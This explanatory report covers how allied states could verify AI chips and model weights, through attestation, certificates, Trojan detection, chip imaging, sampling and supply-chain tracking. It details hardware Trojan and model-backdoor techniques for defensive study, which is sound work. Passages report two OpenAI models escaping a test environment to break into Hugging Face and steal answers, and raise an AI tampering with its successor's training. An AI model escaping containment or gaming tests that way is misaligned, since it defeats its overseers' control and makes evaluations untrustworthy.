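# Verifying AI Chips and Model Weights: Attestation Methods and Joint Standards Among Allied Countries

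## What it means to verify chips and model weights

Verifying an AI chip or a set of model weights means gathering evidence that it is what its supplier says it is and that nobody has altered it since a known point. Model weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. AI chips are the accelerators that do the arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. Both chips and weights pass through many companies, and usually several countries, before the model reaches users. The methods for checking them come from semiconductor inspection, logistics, cryptography and the testing of machine-learning models.

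Luxembourg, for example, signed a partnership in June 2025 with Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. According to the Luxembourg government's *Mistral AI and Luxembourg enter into a strategic partnership* (2025), every product in the deal runs on site, so that sensitive data stays under the state's exclusive control. The Luxembourg government (2026) has since announced a "sovereign chatbot" for all civil servants. The chatbot is called Le Chat and is hosted at the state's IT centre, according to AI4Lux's *Everyday administrative tasks, powered by AI*, a page on a government website.

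A separate Luxembourg project illustrates the hardware that large models need. EuroHPC JU (2026), the European body that buys supercomputers jointly with member countries, has ordered MeluXina-AI, a machine with 1,008 NVIDIA GPUs in Dell servers. The Italian firm E4 will assemble it, and Luxembourg's national computing centre, LuxProvide, will run it. NVIDIA designs such GPUs in the United States, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan.

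Now suppose that an agency runs Mistral's model on a machine of this build. Hosting it at home settles where the data sits and whose courts have power over it. It settles rather little else: Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, reports a Stanford finding that such projects give countries more control over location and jurisdiction but not over the technology underneath. To rule out tampering, the agency would have to know:

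- whether TSMC made the chip that NVIDIA designed, with nothing added;
- whether the chip in the rack is the one that left the factory;
- which firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip) it loaded when it was switched on;
- what state the chip is in now, while it runs;
- whether the weights came from Mistral, in the version Mistral released;
- whether those weights, and no others, are producing the answers;
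- whether anyone planted something in the model during training, before Mistral released it.

### Who could alter what

A chip begins as a description of a circuit. The designer writes most of it and buys some ready-made blocks from other firms, so a dishonest employee or block supplier could add a hardware Trojan, a small extra circuit that does harm under conditions its author chose. The foundry, the factory that turns the finished design into silicon, could do the same. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) describes one such attack. Vendor A designs the chip and tests it after manufacture, but vendor B, a foundry or block supplier, tampers with the circuit before those tests. The change makes the chip's multiply-and-add units wear out faster. The aim is for the chip to pass vendor A's tests and start making errors later, in a customer's machine.

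A chip passes through board makers, server builders, distributors and freight companies on its way from the factory to the data centre. These companies would find it hard to alter the chip's circuits, but they can swap it for a counterfeit or used one, or rewrite the firmware stored on a board. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), by the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes hardware-security standards, warns that a complex supply chain has more points where counterfeit parts can enter.

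The data-centre operator has physical access and administrator rights, so it can change firmware and drivers, load a different weights file, or read data passing between components. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes an attack in which someone at the machine reads the unencrypted traffic between processor and GPU and recovers an entire model from it. Luxembourg's agency faces less risk from its operator than a customer renting cloud capacity does, because the state is the operator. The Trusted Computing Group also considers a harder case, in which a government compels a cloud provider to install compromised software.

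Interference at these hardware stages can change the answers a chatbot gives its users. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports on research in which hacked hardware led chatbots to give faulty and dangerous answers.

Model weights have their own supply chain, starting with the developer, whose staff can alter the training data, the training code or the finished file. Outsiders can also tamper with the training data by planting text on public websites that the developer later collects. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that the data for the later stages of training comes mostly from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. They worry more about an attacker replacing the real model with a poisoned one trained elsewhere than about someone damaging the finished weights directly, by zeroing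 some or adding noise, because such damage shows up when the weights are compared with the developer's saved checkpoints.

Many users then download the weights from a model hub, a website where developers publish them. Hub staff, an intruder or an uploader with a lookalike name could supply a different file. That file can do harm even if the model in it is sound. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued with agencies of seven other countries, describes model files carrying malicious code that runs as soon as a user loads them, and notes that such files still get past the security checks of popular platforms. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a leading hub, to steal answers, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's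 rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026). An intruder with permission to write files on a hub could also replace them.

Banerjee and Aarne rank who might attempt any of this against a leading AI developer. They think states are the most likely attackers because they have money, know of undisclosed software flaws, and have a record of sabotaging industrial systems. They rate insiders as moderately likely and single out executives, who can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. Terrorist groups might try but are less likely to succeed. Ordinary criminals rank low because stealing weights or extorting ransoms pays better than corrupting a model. The list also includes an AI system that tampers with the training of its successor. They doubt that current models could do this but expect the ability to arrive soon.

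### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A supplier who calls a chip or a model "secure" may mean any of four things. It is genuine: it came from the maker named on it. It is unchanged: it matches a reference that somebody recorded earlier. It is secret: nobody unauthorised has read or copied it. Or it behaves well: it does its job and does nothing harmful besides. Engineers call the second property integrity and the third confidentiality. Any of the four can hold while another fails, as these cases show. (A hash, in the second row, is a short value computed from a file, which changes whenever the file does.)

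| Case | Genuine | Unchanged | Secret | Behaves well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's unreleased weights and leaves the originals alone | yes | yes | no | yes |
| An impostor publishes a model under a known developer's name, and the download matches the hash on the impostor's page | no | yes | no | perhaps |
| A technician loads altered firmware onto a real NVIDIA chip | yes | no | perhaps | perhaps |
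| An agency compresses its licensed weights to fit a smaller machine | yes | no | yes | yes |
| A developer releases an encrypted model without noticing the backdoor inside | yes | yes | yes | no |

A backdoor, in the last row, is a hidden function that a secret trigger activates. That row causes the most trouble in practice because cryptography does not help with it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system that lets a funding agency prove to a rejected applicant which model and scoring rules it used to score the proposal. Bicakci notes that a badly trained model, applied consistently, passes every check and still gives poor scores.

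Definitions of integrity vary. Banerjee and Aarne count a model as lacking integrity if someone poisoned its training data, even if the file never changed after release. A hash can test only whether a file matches a reference, which is a narrower property, and the reference itself may be bad.

Whether a model behaves well also depends on the chip it runs on. *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (2026) considers a supplier who receives a customer's weights, builds an accelerator tailored to them and delivers both. The supplier can modify both so that the model appears harmless on a trusted machine but misbehaves on the delivered one. Buyers of standard GPUs are less exposed because the chip maker never handles their weights, though the chip and model suppliers could still collude. Even so, passing a test on one machine is weaker evidence of how a model will behave on another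 than it may appear.

### Hashes, keys and measurements

The checks on weights, firmware and running chips all use a small set of cryptographic tools, the simplest of which is the hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns the word "hello" into 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into 64 quite different ones beginning 185f8db3. It also turns a weights file of several hundred gigabytes into 64 characters, which change if a single weight changes. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so if an agency's copy gives the hash that the developer published, the copy is exact. New Zealand's NCSC cautions that this comparison cannot detect tampering that happened before publication, because the published hash would already reflect it.

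Someone who can replace a file on a website can usually also replace the hash published beside it. A digital signature lets users detect the swap. The developer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. The developer uses the private key to compute a signature over the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. For example, an impostor who copies Mistral's model card and logo still can't sign a file as Mistral without Mistral's private key.

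The checker still needs to know that the public key belongs to Mistral, or to a certain chip. Certificates establish this. A chip might hold its own key and a certificate for that key, signed with a factory key. A second certificate, signed with the manufacturer's main key, would then authenticate the factory key. This certificate chain ends at a key that the checker already has on file and trusts. NVIDIA's procedure for checking its GPUs broadly follows this pattern.

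A measurement is a hash of firmware, software or settings that a machine records before it runs them. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) describes how checks based on such measurements work, using a machine with three layers as an example. It was published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body behind most internet standards. In the example, code in read-only memory runs first. It measures the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system, and then hands over to it. The bootloader measures the operating system's core in the same way. If somebody has altered the bootloader, its measurement will be different, and the bootloader has no chance to falsify that measurement because the read-only code recorded it before the bootloader ran. No lower layer measures the read-only code, so everyone has to assume that it behaves correctly. A component trusted in this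 way is called the root of trust.

The people who run a machine can ordinarily read everything in its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the processor that prevents this by encrypting its own memory. It also keeps measurements of what it has loaded. Intel and AMD sell server processors with TEEs. If Bicakci's funding agency rented a cloud server and ran its model in a TEE, an administrator at the cloud company who copied the server's memory would get only encrypted data.

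### Who checks, and what they check

In remote attestation, a machine signs its measurements and sends them to someone elsewhere. Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among several roles. In the Luxembourg example, the server with its GPUs is the attester, which produces the evidence. The verifier examines the evidence and passes a result to the relying party. Here the relying party is the agency, which must decide whether to send its files to that server.

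The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the device keeps its key safe and takes accurate measurements. A reference-value provider supplies the measurements that approved firmware and software should give. A 2026 text in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* explains that a separate verifier exists because evidence can be too complicated to expect every relying party to judge it. One organisation may hold several roles. A chip maker can easily be endorser, reference-value provider and verifier at once, which is convenient but leaves nobody outside the company to notice its mistakes.

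The relying party can get the result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the machine obtains a result from the verifier and presents it to the relying party. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the raw evidence and forwards it to a verifier of its choice. If several countries use the passport model, they need a common format for results and must accept one another's verifiers, but the evidence can stay specific to each manufacturer.

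Bicakci reduces the examination itself to three checks. The processor signs a report of the form

$$A = \mathrm{Sign}_{\mathrm{CPU}}(M \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{timestamp})$$

where $M$ is the measurement, the bars mean that the items are joined end to end, and the nonce is an unpredictable number that the checker has just sent.

1. The signature must be valid, under a certificate chain that leads back to the manufacturer. A counterfeit chip without a certified key fails here.
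2. The measurement must match the reference value. Altered firmware fails, and so does an honest update that nobody has yet added to the list.
3. The nonce must be fresh, meaning the same number that the checker sent, returned within a set time. Otherwise an operator could record a good report in January, alter the machine in February and replay the recording in March.

The third check uses a fresh nonce to prove that the machine signed the report just now, but the values inside may be much older, as Birkholz and colleagues note. For example, a measurement taken at start-up may describe the machine as it was months ago. None of the checks protects anything by itself. The Trusted Computing Group notes that a verifier must be able to withhold something, such as access to data, from a machine that fails; a verifier that only files reports that nobody reads has no effect on security.

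### Where the checking stops

Each check compares one thing with another, which must itself be checked. Trust in a signature depends on the signing key, then on that key's certificate, then on the manufacturer's main key, and finally on the people and machines that guard the main key. Birkholz and colleagues use "roots of trust" for the parts that somebody has to vouch for because no evidence about them exists. They find the same regress in the factory, where a manufacturer that puts a secret key into a chip must protect it on the way with another key, which someone must have installed safely beforehand. In practice the series ends partly in physical measures, which can be as simple as a locked door.

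Adding more electronics to the chip doesn't solve this problem. *BARE-AI* (2026) proposes built-in monitors that catch attackers flipping individual bits of a model's weights, but acknowledges that a Trojan added during design or manufacture could bypass any monitor on the same chip. If an attacker takes over the trusted firmware, the only protection left is whatever the rest of the machine provides.

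The components that verifiers assume to be secure are not always secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's technologies for trusted execution environments and hardware roots of trust. The count partly reflects how hard people are looking, but being "rooted in hardware" is still not enough to establish that a system is secure.

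How far to check a chip's supply chain depends on the opponent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that before rival powers trusted a shared data centre, they would need confidence that none of the many firms behind the chips, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a weakness. Processors with openly published designs exist, but they are far slower than current AI chips. The paper also acknowledges that hardware backdoors aren't a concern in most security situations. A ministry using AI to draft letters can probably trust TSMC without further checks, though an army may not want to.

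Any scheme still requires trust in some parties after all the checks have passed. Bicakci lists three: the processor's manufacturer, the developers of the TEE's firmware and the service that verifies the reports. For high-stakes decisions, he suggests using TEEs from more than one manufacturer. He also wants an independent body to keep the list of reference values, since an agency that maintains its own list is in effect checking itself. The Trusted Computing Group would add the software's auditors to the trusted parties, because a customer learns little from a matching hash if no outsider has examined the program behind it.

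With a sound report from a TEE, the agency in Luxembourg would no longer have to trust every administrator with a login to the server. It would still have to trust NVIDIA and TSMC. It would also have to trust Mistral, because a model that runs on one's own machines can still behave maliciously if the people who trained it were not trustworthy (ekr, *AI security policy*, 2026).

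## Checking that a chip was made as designed

A GPU whose circuits were deliberately altered before it left the factory could still sign valid attestation reports. Inspectors therefore have to look for such alterations, known as hardware Trojans, by checking the design files, running electrical tests and, if the stakes justify it, examining the chip under a microscope.

A Trojan usually has a trigger and a payload. The trigger detects a rare event, such as a particular number arriving in a register. The payload then might corrupt a result, leak a key or switch off a protection. An attacker wants the event to be so rare that nobody testing the chip will cause it by accident.

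### Where a Trojan can get in

Engineers describe a chip in a specialised programming language and license ready-made blocks for common functions. Design software translates the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections, then positions the gates and routes the wires. The resulting layout file gives the exact shape of every layer. The foundry makes masks from the layout, uses them to print the layers onto silicon, and passes the finished dies to a packaging firm. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that separate teams around the world often handle these steps, and that a rogue engineer at any of them could interfere.

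A Trojan can enter a chip design through a licensed block. *Evil from Within* (2023) describes a Trojan in Xilinx's Vitis AI DPU, a commercial block for running neural networks. It causes a vision model to read stop signs as right-of-way signs. A Trojan can also enter through design software. FINN is a tool that turns a neural network into a hardware design, and the attack in *FINN-Tro* (2026) inserts a Trojan while FINN generates the code for the network's last layer. The model and weights are unchanged, so comparing their hashes would not reveal the Trojan. Once a counter triggers it, the Trojan changes or swaps the scores the network uses to pick its answer. No step of the design process produced a warning, and the finished circuit ran at nearly normal speed while giving worse answers.

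An attacker at the foundry can edit the layout file, the masks or the chemistry of the silicon. A packaging firm receives finished dies, so it could more easily swap a die or add an extra one than change a circuit. Similarly, someone handling a board in transit might add a component to it.

These circuits can be tiny. In *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?*, a Trojan in a small language-model accelerator takes up four lookup tables and six flip-flops (one-bit memory cells). It raises the estimated power draw from 10.294 to 10.301 watts.

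No company or government has publicly confirmed finding an AI chip that a foundry had tampered with. In *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans*, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues (2014) wrote that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. Researchers built all the Trojans described here, and the available checks miss some of them, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring.

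### Two classic demonstrations

Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that swapping the dopant type in parts of a transistor can fix its output permanently at 0 or 1. The attacker adds no wires or transistors, so the chip's visible structure stays the same.

They applied the idea to a design derived from the random-number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator produces each 128-bit output $r$ by encrypting an internal value $c$ under a key $K$, using the AES cipher:

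$$r = \mathrm{AES}_K(c)$$

Normally an attacker knows neither $K$ nor $c$ and has $2^{128}$ possibilities to try. The Trojan fixes all of $K$ and all but $n$ bits of $c$. With $n = 32$, an attacker who knows the fixed values has about four billion possibilities left, which an ordinary computer can try quickly. The numbers look random to anyone else, and they passed the standard statistical tests. The Trojan alters only four of the 32 transistors in each flip-flop it affects.

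Intel's design also tests itself at power-up by comparing a 32-bit checksum of its outputs with a stored value. Becker and colleagues evaded this test by searching in simulation for fixed values that produce the right checksum, which takes around two billion attempts. The self-test still catches ordinary manufacturing faults, so it doesn't look suspicious.

Yang and colleagues' A2 Trojan does have a trigger, and they manufactured it. It is a small analogue circuit that fits into an empty space in a finished layout. Each time a chosen wire switches, a small capacitor $C_u$ passes some charge to a larger one, $C_m$, whose voltage $V_0$ rises by

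$$\Delta V = \frac{C_u\,(V_{DD} - V_0)}{C_u + C_m}$$

where $V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage. Charge also leaks away all the time. If the wire switches only occasionally, the leakage keeps the voltage low. If an attacker's program makes it switch rapidly, the voltage crosses a threshold after roughly seven to fourteen switches, and the circuit changes the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. The program then has full control of the processor.

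The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C, and none of five ordinary benchmark programs triggered it. It occupied less than 0.08% of the chip. The analogue trigger needs as few as one logic cell, while a purely digital version would have needed 91.

### Testing without opening the chip

A designer can look for Trojans before manufacture, when they are still cheap to remove. Islam, Tabassum and colleagues review the methods in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (2025): formal verification, which proves that a stated property holds for every input; simulation; and fuzzing, which feeds the design large numbers of unusual inputs. These methods can catch a Trojan in a licensed block, but they struggle with large designs and cannot detect anything the foundry adds later. The review also found no standard platform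 for testing the security of AI accelerators. Most of the research concerns GPUs, with little on Google's TPUs or newer chips such as Groq's.

Automated detectors search the netlist for structures typical of Trojans, and their results depend heavily on the test. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) used hand-written rules and scored 2.957 out of 3 on infected designs from a 2025 contest. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) hid Trojan-like circuits in much larger designs, and leading machine-learning detectors failed to find them. That study predates the hand-written rules, which may do better. But public test designs are far smaller than real chips, so a near-perfect score on them is weak evidence about a GPU.

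Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room to insert a Trojan. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) set four teams totalling 23 designers against three attackers. The designers hardened layouts for a 7-nanometre process (the label names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits). Even the highly optimised layouts still had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

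Electrical testing after manufacture leaves the chip intact and adds little cost, because factories already run test patterns through finished chips to weed out defective ones. It can catch a Trojan that is always active and gives wrong results, but it is poor at catching one with a rare trigger. Becker and colleagues explain that engineers choose the patterns to exercise the gates in the design, which do not include the Trojan's gates. If a trigger responds to a single 64-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. In the language-model accelerator, between 50,000 and 100,000 random inputs never activated the Trojan.

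Testers can also measure a chip's power use, heat, radio emissions and signal delays, then compare them with those of a "golden chip" that they know is clean. These tests are also cheap and don't damage the chip. They work best on large Trojans. Becker and colleagues put the smallest Trojan they can usually detect at between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the design. On a chip with 100 billion transistors, even the lower limit would let a Trojan of up to ten million transistors go unnoticed. A2 is far smaller than that. Yang and colleagues estimated that its trigger drew at most half a microwatt, while power readings for the whole processor varied by up to three microwatts.

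Obtaining a golden chip is difficult because confirming that a chip is clean usually means taking it apart. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) avoids the need for one by sorting recordings of a chip's electromagnetic emissions into groups. On an encryption circuit with four different Trojans, the method clearly separated normal operation from operation with a Trojan active. However, the Trojan has to be active during the recording, so this method also fails when the trigger is rare.

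### Opening the chip

Imaging can reveal a Trojan whether or not it has been triggered. The best public experiment is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), by Puschner, Moos and colleagues. They ground and etched away the silicon from the back of four chips, made on 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes, to expose the bottom layer, which contains the logic cells. This process destroys the chip. They then photographed the layer with a scanning electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the layout file.

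The team could not add Trojans to chips that already existed, so Moos altered the design files to no longer match the chips, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. Each chip had ten discrepancies at random positions: four extra cells where the file showed only filler, and six cells of the wrong type. The searchers, who did not know where to look, found 37 of the 40 discrepancies. All three they missed were cells of the wrong type on the 28 nm chip. The software also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, some caused by dust, and a person would have to examine each one.

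Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same photographs in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* with a better method, comparing the positions of vias, the small vertical contacts in each cell. They found every replaced cell, but on the 65 nm chip their software misidentified bright specks as vias and raised thousands of false alarms.

| Process | Logic cells | Imaging time | Added cells found (false alarms) | Replaced cells found (false alarms) | Replaced cells, Dorschel and colleagues (false alarms) |
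|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | about 34 h | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (136) | 6 of 6 (30) |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | about 23 h | 4 of 4 (0) | 6 of 6 (6) | 6 of 6 (over 5,000) |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | about 53 h | 4 of 4 (4) | 6 of 6 (11) | 6 of 6 (16) |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | about 36 h | 4 of 4 (17) | 3 of 6 (343) | 6 of 6 (91) |

The perfect score depends on which cells Moos changed. A cleverer attacker would pick cells that look alike. On the 28 nm process, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells with different functions and identical via patterns. Most pair an inverter, which swaps 0 and 1, with a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. Swapping two such cells in the layout of Ibex, an open processor design, gave every program full privileges. They made this change only in design files, not in a manufactured chip. The change also had no trigger, so any program that attempted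 a forbidden operation would expose it.

If designers act early, they can remedy this with little effect on the chip's size or power use. When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine lookalike cell types from the 28 nm design, it grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

Dopant changes are easier to see than Becker and colleagues assumed. In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) made them visible with an electron microscope and with an ion beam, on a chip built for the purpose. Dorschel and colleagues expect that imaging a whole die at that quality would be costly.

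The size of AI chips is a serious obstacle to checking them. The area photographed on the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre, while a large data-centre GPU measures around 800 square millimetres. At the same speed, one microscope would need more than three years to photograph the whole GPU. GPUs also use much finer processes, which require sharper images. Dorschel and colleagues predict that lookalike cells will become more common as features shrink, but their evidence covers only four cell libraries.

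X-rays could in principle show a chip's interior without destroying it. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports images of a modern commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, sharp enough for current circuits. But the researchers first cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, and a large GPU has about 40 million times the area of that sample. The institute also imaged a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, using a second technique that needs no cutting. Both techniques used a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Commercial laboratory machines typically reach a resolution of only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). The institute's team acknowledges in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (Aidukas, Phillips and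 colleagues, 2025) that such methods are still too slow for large-scale chip inspection.

### How many chips to open

Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can only inspect a sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose that a fraction $f$ of a large batch contains a Trojan and that inspection always finds it. A randomly chosen chip is clean with probability $1-f$, so the chance that $n$ inspections find at least one bad chip is

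$$P = 1-(1-f)^n$$

For $f = 1\%$ and 95% confidence, $n$ must be at least $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.1$, so 299 chips are needed. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $9 million, not including the microscope.

The result depends on how the attacker inserted the Trojan. A foundry prints many chips from one set of masks, so an attacker who alters the layout file before the masks are made puts the Trojan into all of them. Then $f$ is close to 100%, and opening one chip could be enough. Targeting only selected customers takes more effort, such as making a second set of masks or swapping dies after manufacture, but a state could probably do it.

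Sampling is nearly useless against such an attacker. If ten chips in a production run of a million are bad, finding at least one with 95% confidence requires inspecting about 259,000. (The formula would give 300,000 because it assumes that the sample is a small part of the batch.) Sampling only the delivery to the targeted customer doesn't help much either. If one of the 1,008 GPUs in Luxembourg's MeluXina-AI had a Trojan, opening 299 of them would give a 30% chance of finding it. A 95% chance would require destroying 958 GPUs, leaving 50 for the supercomputer.

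The formula also assumes perfect inspection. If each inspection had an independent 50% chance of detecting the Trojan, the buyer would have to inspect 598 chips instead of 299. The same imaging would miss a swap of lookalike cells on every chip, so no sample would be large enough to find one. The buyer must also choose the chips at random, without letting the supplier know which ones will be inspected.

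### Securing the factory instead

In a 2005 report cited by Becker and colleagues, the US Defense Science Board raised concerns about the military's reliance on chips made abroad. One response is to buy only from accredited factories, as the US Department of Defense does for some sensitive systems. Auditors examine the factory's staff, access controls and handling of design files, and the buyer keeps every chip. However, accreditation is evidence about procedures, and a corrupt insider may still get round them. It also helps only if an accredited factory can make the chip, which severely limits its use for leading AI accelerators.

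Some of the same controls are available at any foundry. Dorschel and colleagues recommend starting with authenticated layout files, strict access rules and a log of every change. Next, they recommend barring lookalike cells and running electrical tests routinely, with microscope inspection reserved for designs that justify the expense. That order also makes sense for AI chips, because inspectors could photograph only a small part of a GPU in a reasonable time.

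Split manufacturing divides the work between two foundries. One makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and the other adds the upper wiring. The first foundry sees millions of gates but not how they all connect, so it has trouble working out which one controls a privilege check, for example. An attacker attempting A2 would need that information, since Yang and colleagues had to identify both a suitable wire to tap and the right bit to change. Split manufacturing complicates production, because partly finished wafers must move between companies that have to align their layers precisely. The protection disappears if the foundries collude or somebody steals the complete layout. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a way to rate how severe a threat becomes when attackers at several stages cooperate.

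Open designs, including the open root-of-trust chips that some machines use at start-up, let outsiders look for Trojans in the source, but they don't show that the foundry followed it. They may even help an attacker at the foundry. Yang and colleagues note that a public specification makes it easier to find the right place in the layout to insert a Trojan.

An agency like Luxembourg's can do very little of this itself. It could send a few GPUs to a laboratory, but without NVIDIA's layout files the laboratory could only compare the GPUs with one another, and would miss a Trojan present in all of them. It would be more useful for the agency to ask NVIDIA how it protects the files it sends to TSMC, whether it bars lookalike cells, how many chips from each mask set it opens, and which outside body has checked the answers.

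## Tracking a chip from factory to data centre

Even if TSMC made every GPU exactly as NVIDIA designed it, someone could swap one for a counterfeit on the way to Luxembourg. To make that harder, manufacturers put a secret key in each chip, and the buyer can ask for proof, on arrival, that the chip has its key. Governments that restrict chip exports want to use the same key long after delivery to check which country a chip is in.

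### Giving a chip an identity

Anyone can copy a serial number printed on a chip, but a private key inside the silicon is much harder to copy because the chip signs messages with it and never outputs it.

Many factories write a random number into a chip's fuses, which are microscopic links that a pulse of current changes permanently. The chip derives its key from that number. If the factory's equipment chooses the number, a dishonest employee could keep a copy. Some designs avoid this by generating the number inside the chip, which then outputs only the public key.

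Other chips compute their secret key at each startup instead of storing it. When a block of memory powers up, each cell settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny accidental differences between its transistors. Engineers call such a circuit a physically unclonable function. The pattern is nearly the same every time, and the chip uses error correction to get the same key despite the few cells that change.

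At the factory, the manufacturer reads each chip's public key and issues a certificate linking it to the chip's model and serial number. A buyer can then have the chip sign a nonce and check the signature against that certificate. NVIDIA has built such keys into its data-centre GPUs since the H100. The cost per chip is small because factories already connect each chip to test equipment.

A valid reply proves that the device holds a key that NVIDIA certified. A worn-out GPU sold as new would also pass, because its key is genuine. The check fails if a thief copies keys at the factory. Theft of the factory's signing key would be worse, because the thief could then certify any number of counterfeits. A copied key could result in two machines answering under the same identity, but only someone who collects replies from both would notice.

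### Listing the parts of a server

A server also contains memory modules, network cards, drives and power supplies, many of which have a serial number but no key. The Trusted Computing Group's platform certificate lists these parts together. After assembling a server, the manufacturer runs a program that reads each part's make, model and serial number, and the manufacturer then signs the list. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) can hold a similar list in another format. The platform certificate also identifies the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip with its own certified key. Copying the certificate to another server doesn't work, because that server's TPM can't sign with the right key.

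Parts lists go out of date when a machine changes hands. E4, for example, assembles the MeluXina-AI supercomputer using Dell servers. If Dell signed a list at its factory and E4 then added network cards, the list would no longer match the server. E4 could fix this with a delta platform certificate, a signed supplement recording which parts it added, removed or replaced. The buyer has to decide beforehand whose supplements to accept, because a dishonest integrator could sign for a bad part.

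### The test on arrival

NIST's guide to checking a delivered machine is SP 1800-34, *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), which demonstrates the method on commercial laptops and servers. Adapted to an AI server, the test would run as follows:

1. Obtain the platform certificate and the manufacturer's public key separately from the delivery, so that whoever tampers with the crate can't also replace the paperwork.
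2. Start the server on an isolated network, using the buyer's own checking software.
3. Check the signature on the certificate, then send the TPM a nonce to confirm that this is the server the certificate describes.
4. Send each GPU a nonce too, and check its reply against NVIDIA's certificate.
5. Read the list of parts from the machine and compare it with the signed list and any supplements.
6. Keep the server out of use until somebody has explained every difference.

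The last step takes the most judgement, because most differences are innocent.

| What the buyer finds | Innocent explanation | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A GPU with a different serial number | The first one failed a test and the integrator replaced it | A signed supplement naming both GPUs, and a valid reply from the new one |
| A network card that is not on the list | The reseller fitted an optional extra | The order and the reseller's supplement; otherwise remove the card |
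| A missing memory module | It came loose, or somebody stole it | A replacement, and an inspection of the rest of the server |
| A different TPM | A repairer replaced the motherboard | A new platform certificate from the manufacturer, which should also revoke the old one |
| Matching parts but an unfamiliar previous owner | Resale | Proof of sale, a check for reported thefts, and a fresh installation of all firmware |

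The software takes minutes per machine and does no damage, so Luxembourg's computing centre could test all 1,008 GPUs instead of a sample. Most of the cost comes from getting suppliers to keep their lists up to date and from the staff time needed to investigate discrepancies.

The test can still miss counterfeit or added parts that have no key. A counterfeit memory module can report the serial number of the module it replaced, and a device soldered onto the board to tap its wiring may not report anything. To find such a device, an inspector would have to open the case and compare the board with photographs or X-rays of a good one. The test also can't detect later tampering, so NIST has owners repeat the test while the machine is in use.

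### Following chips after the sale

Acceptance tests protect the buyer from the supplier. The US government, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, worries more that the buyer will pass the chips on to somebody else.

Companies used to track chips by having employees watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. This method is expensive and open to abuse. US authorities have also hidden location trackers in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker follows the package or server it is attached to, so it doesn't help once a smuggler finds it or removes the chips.

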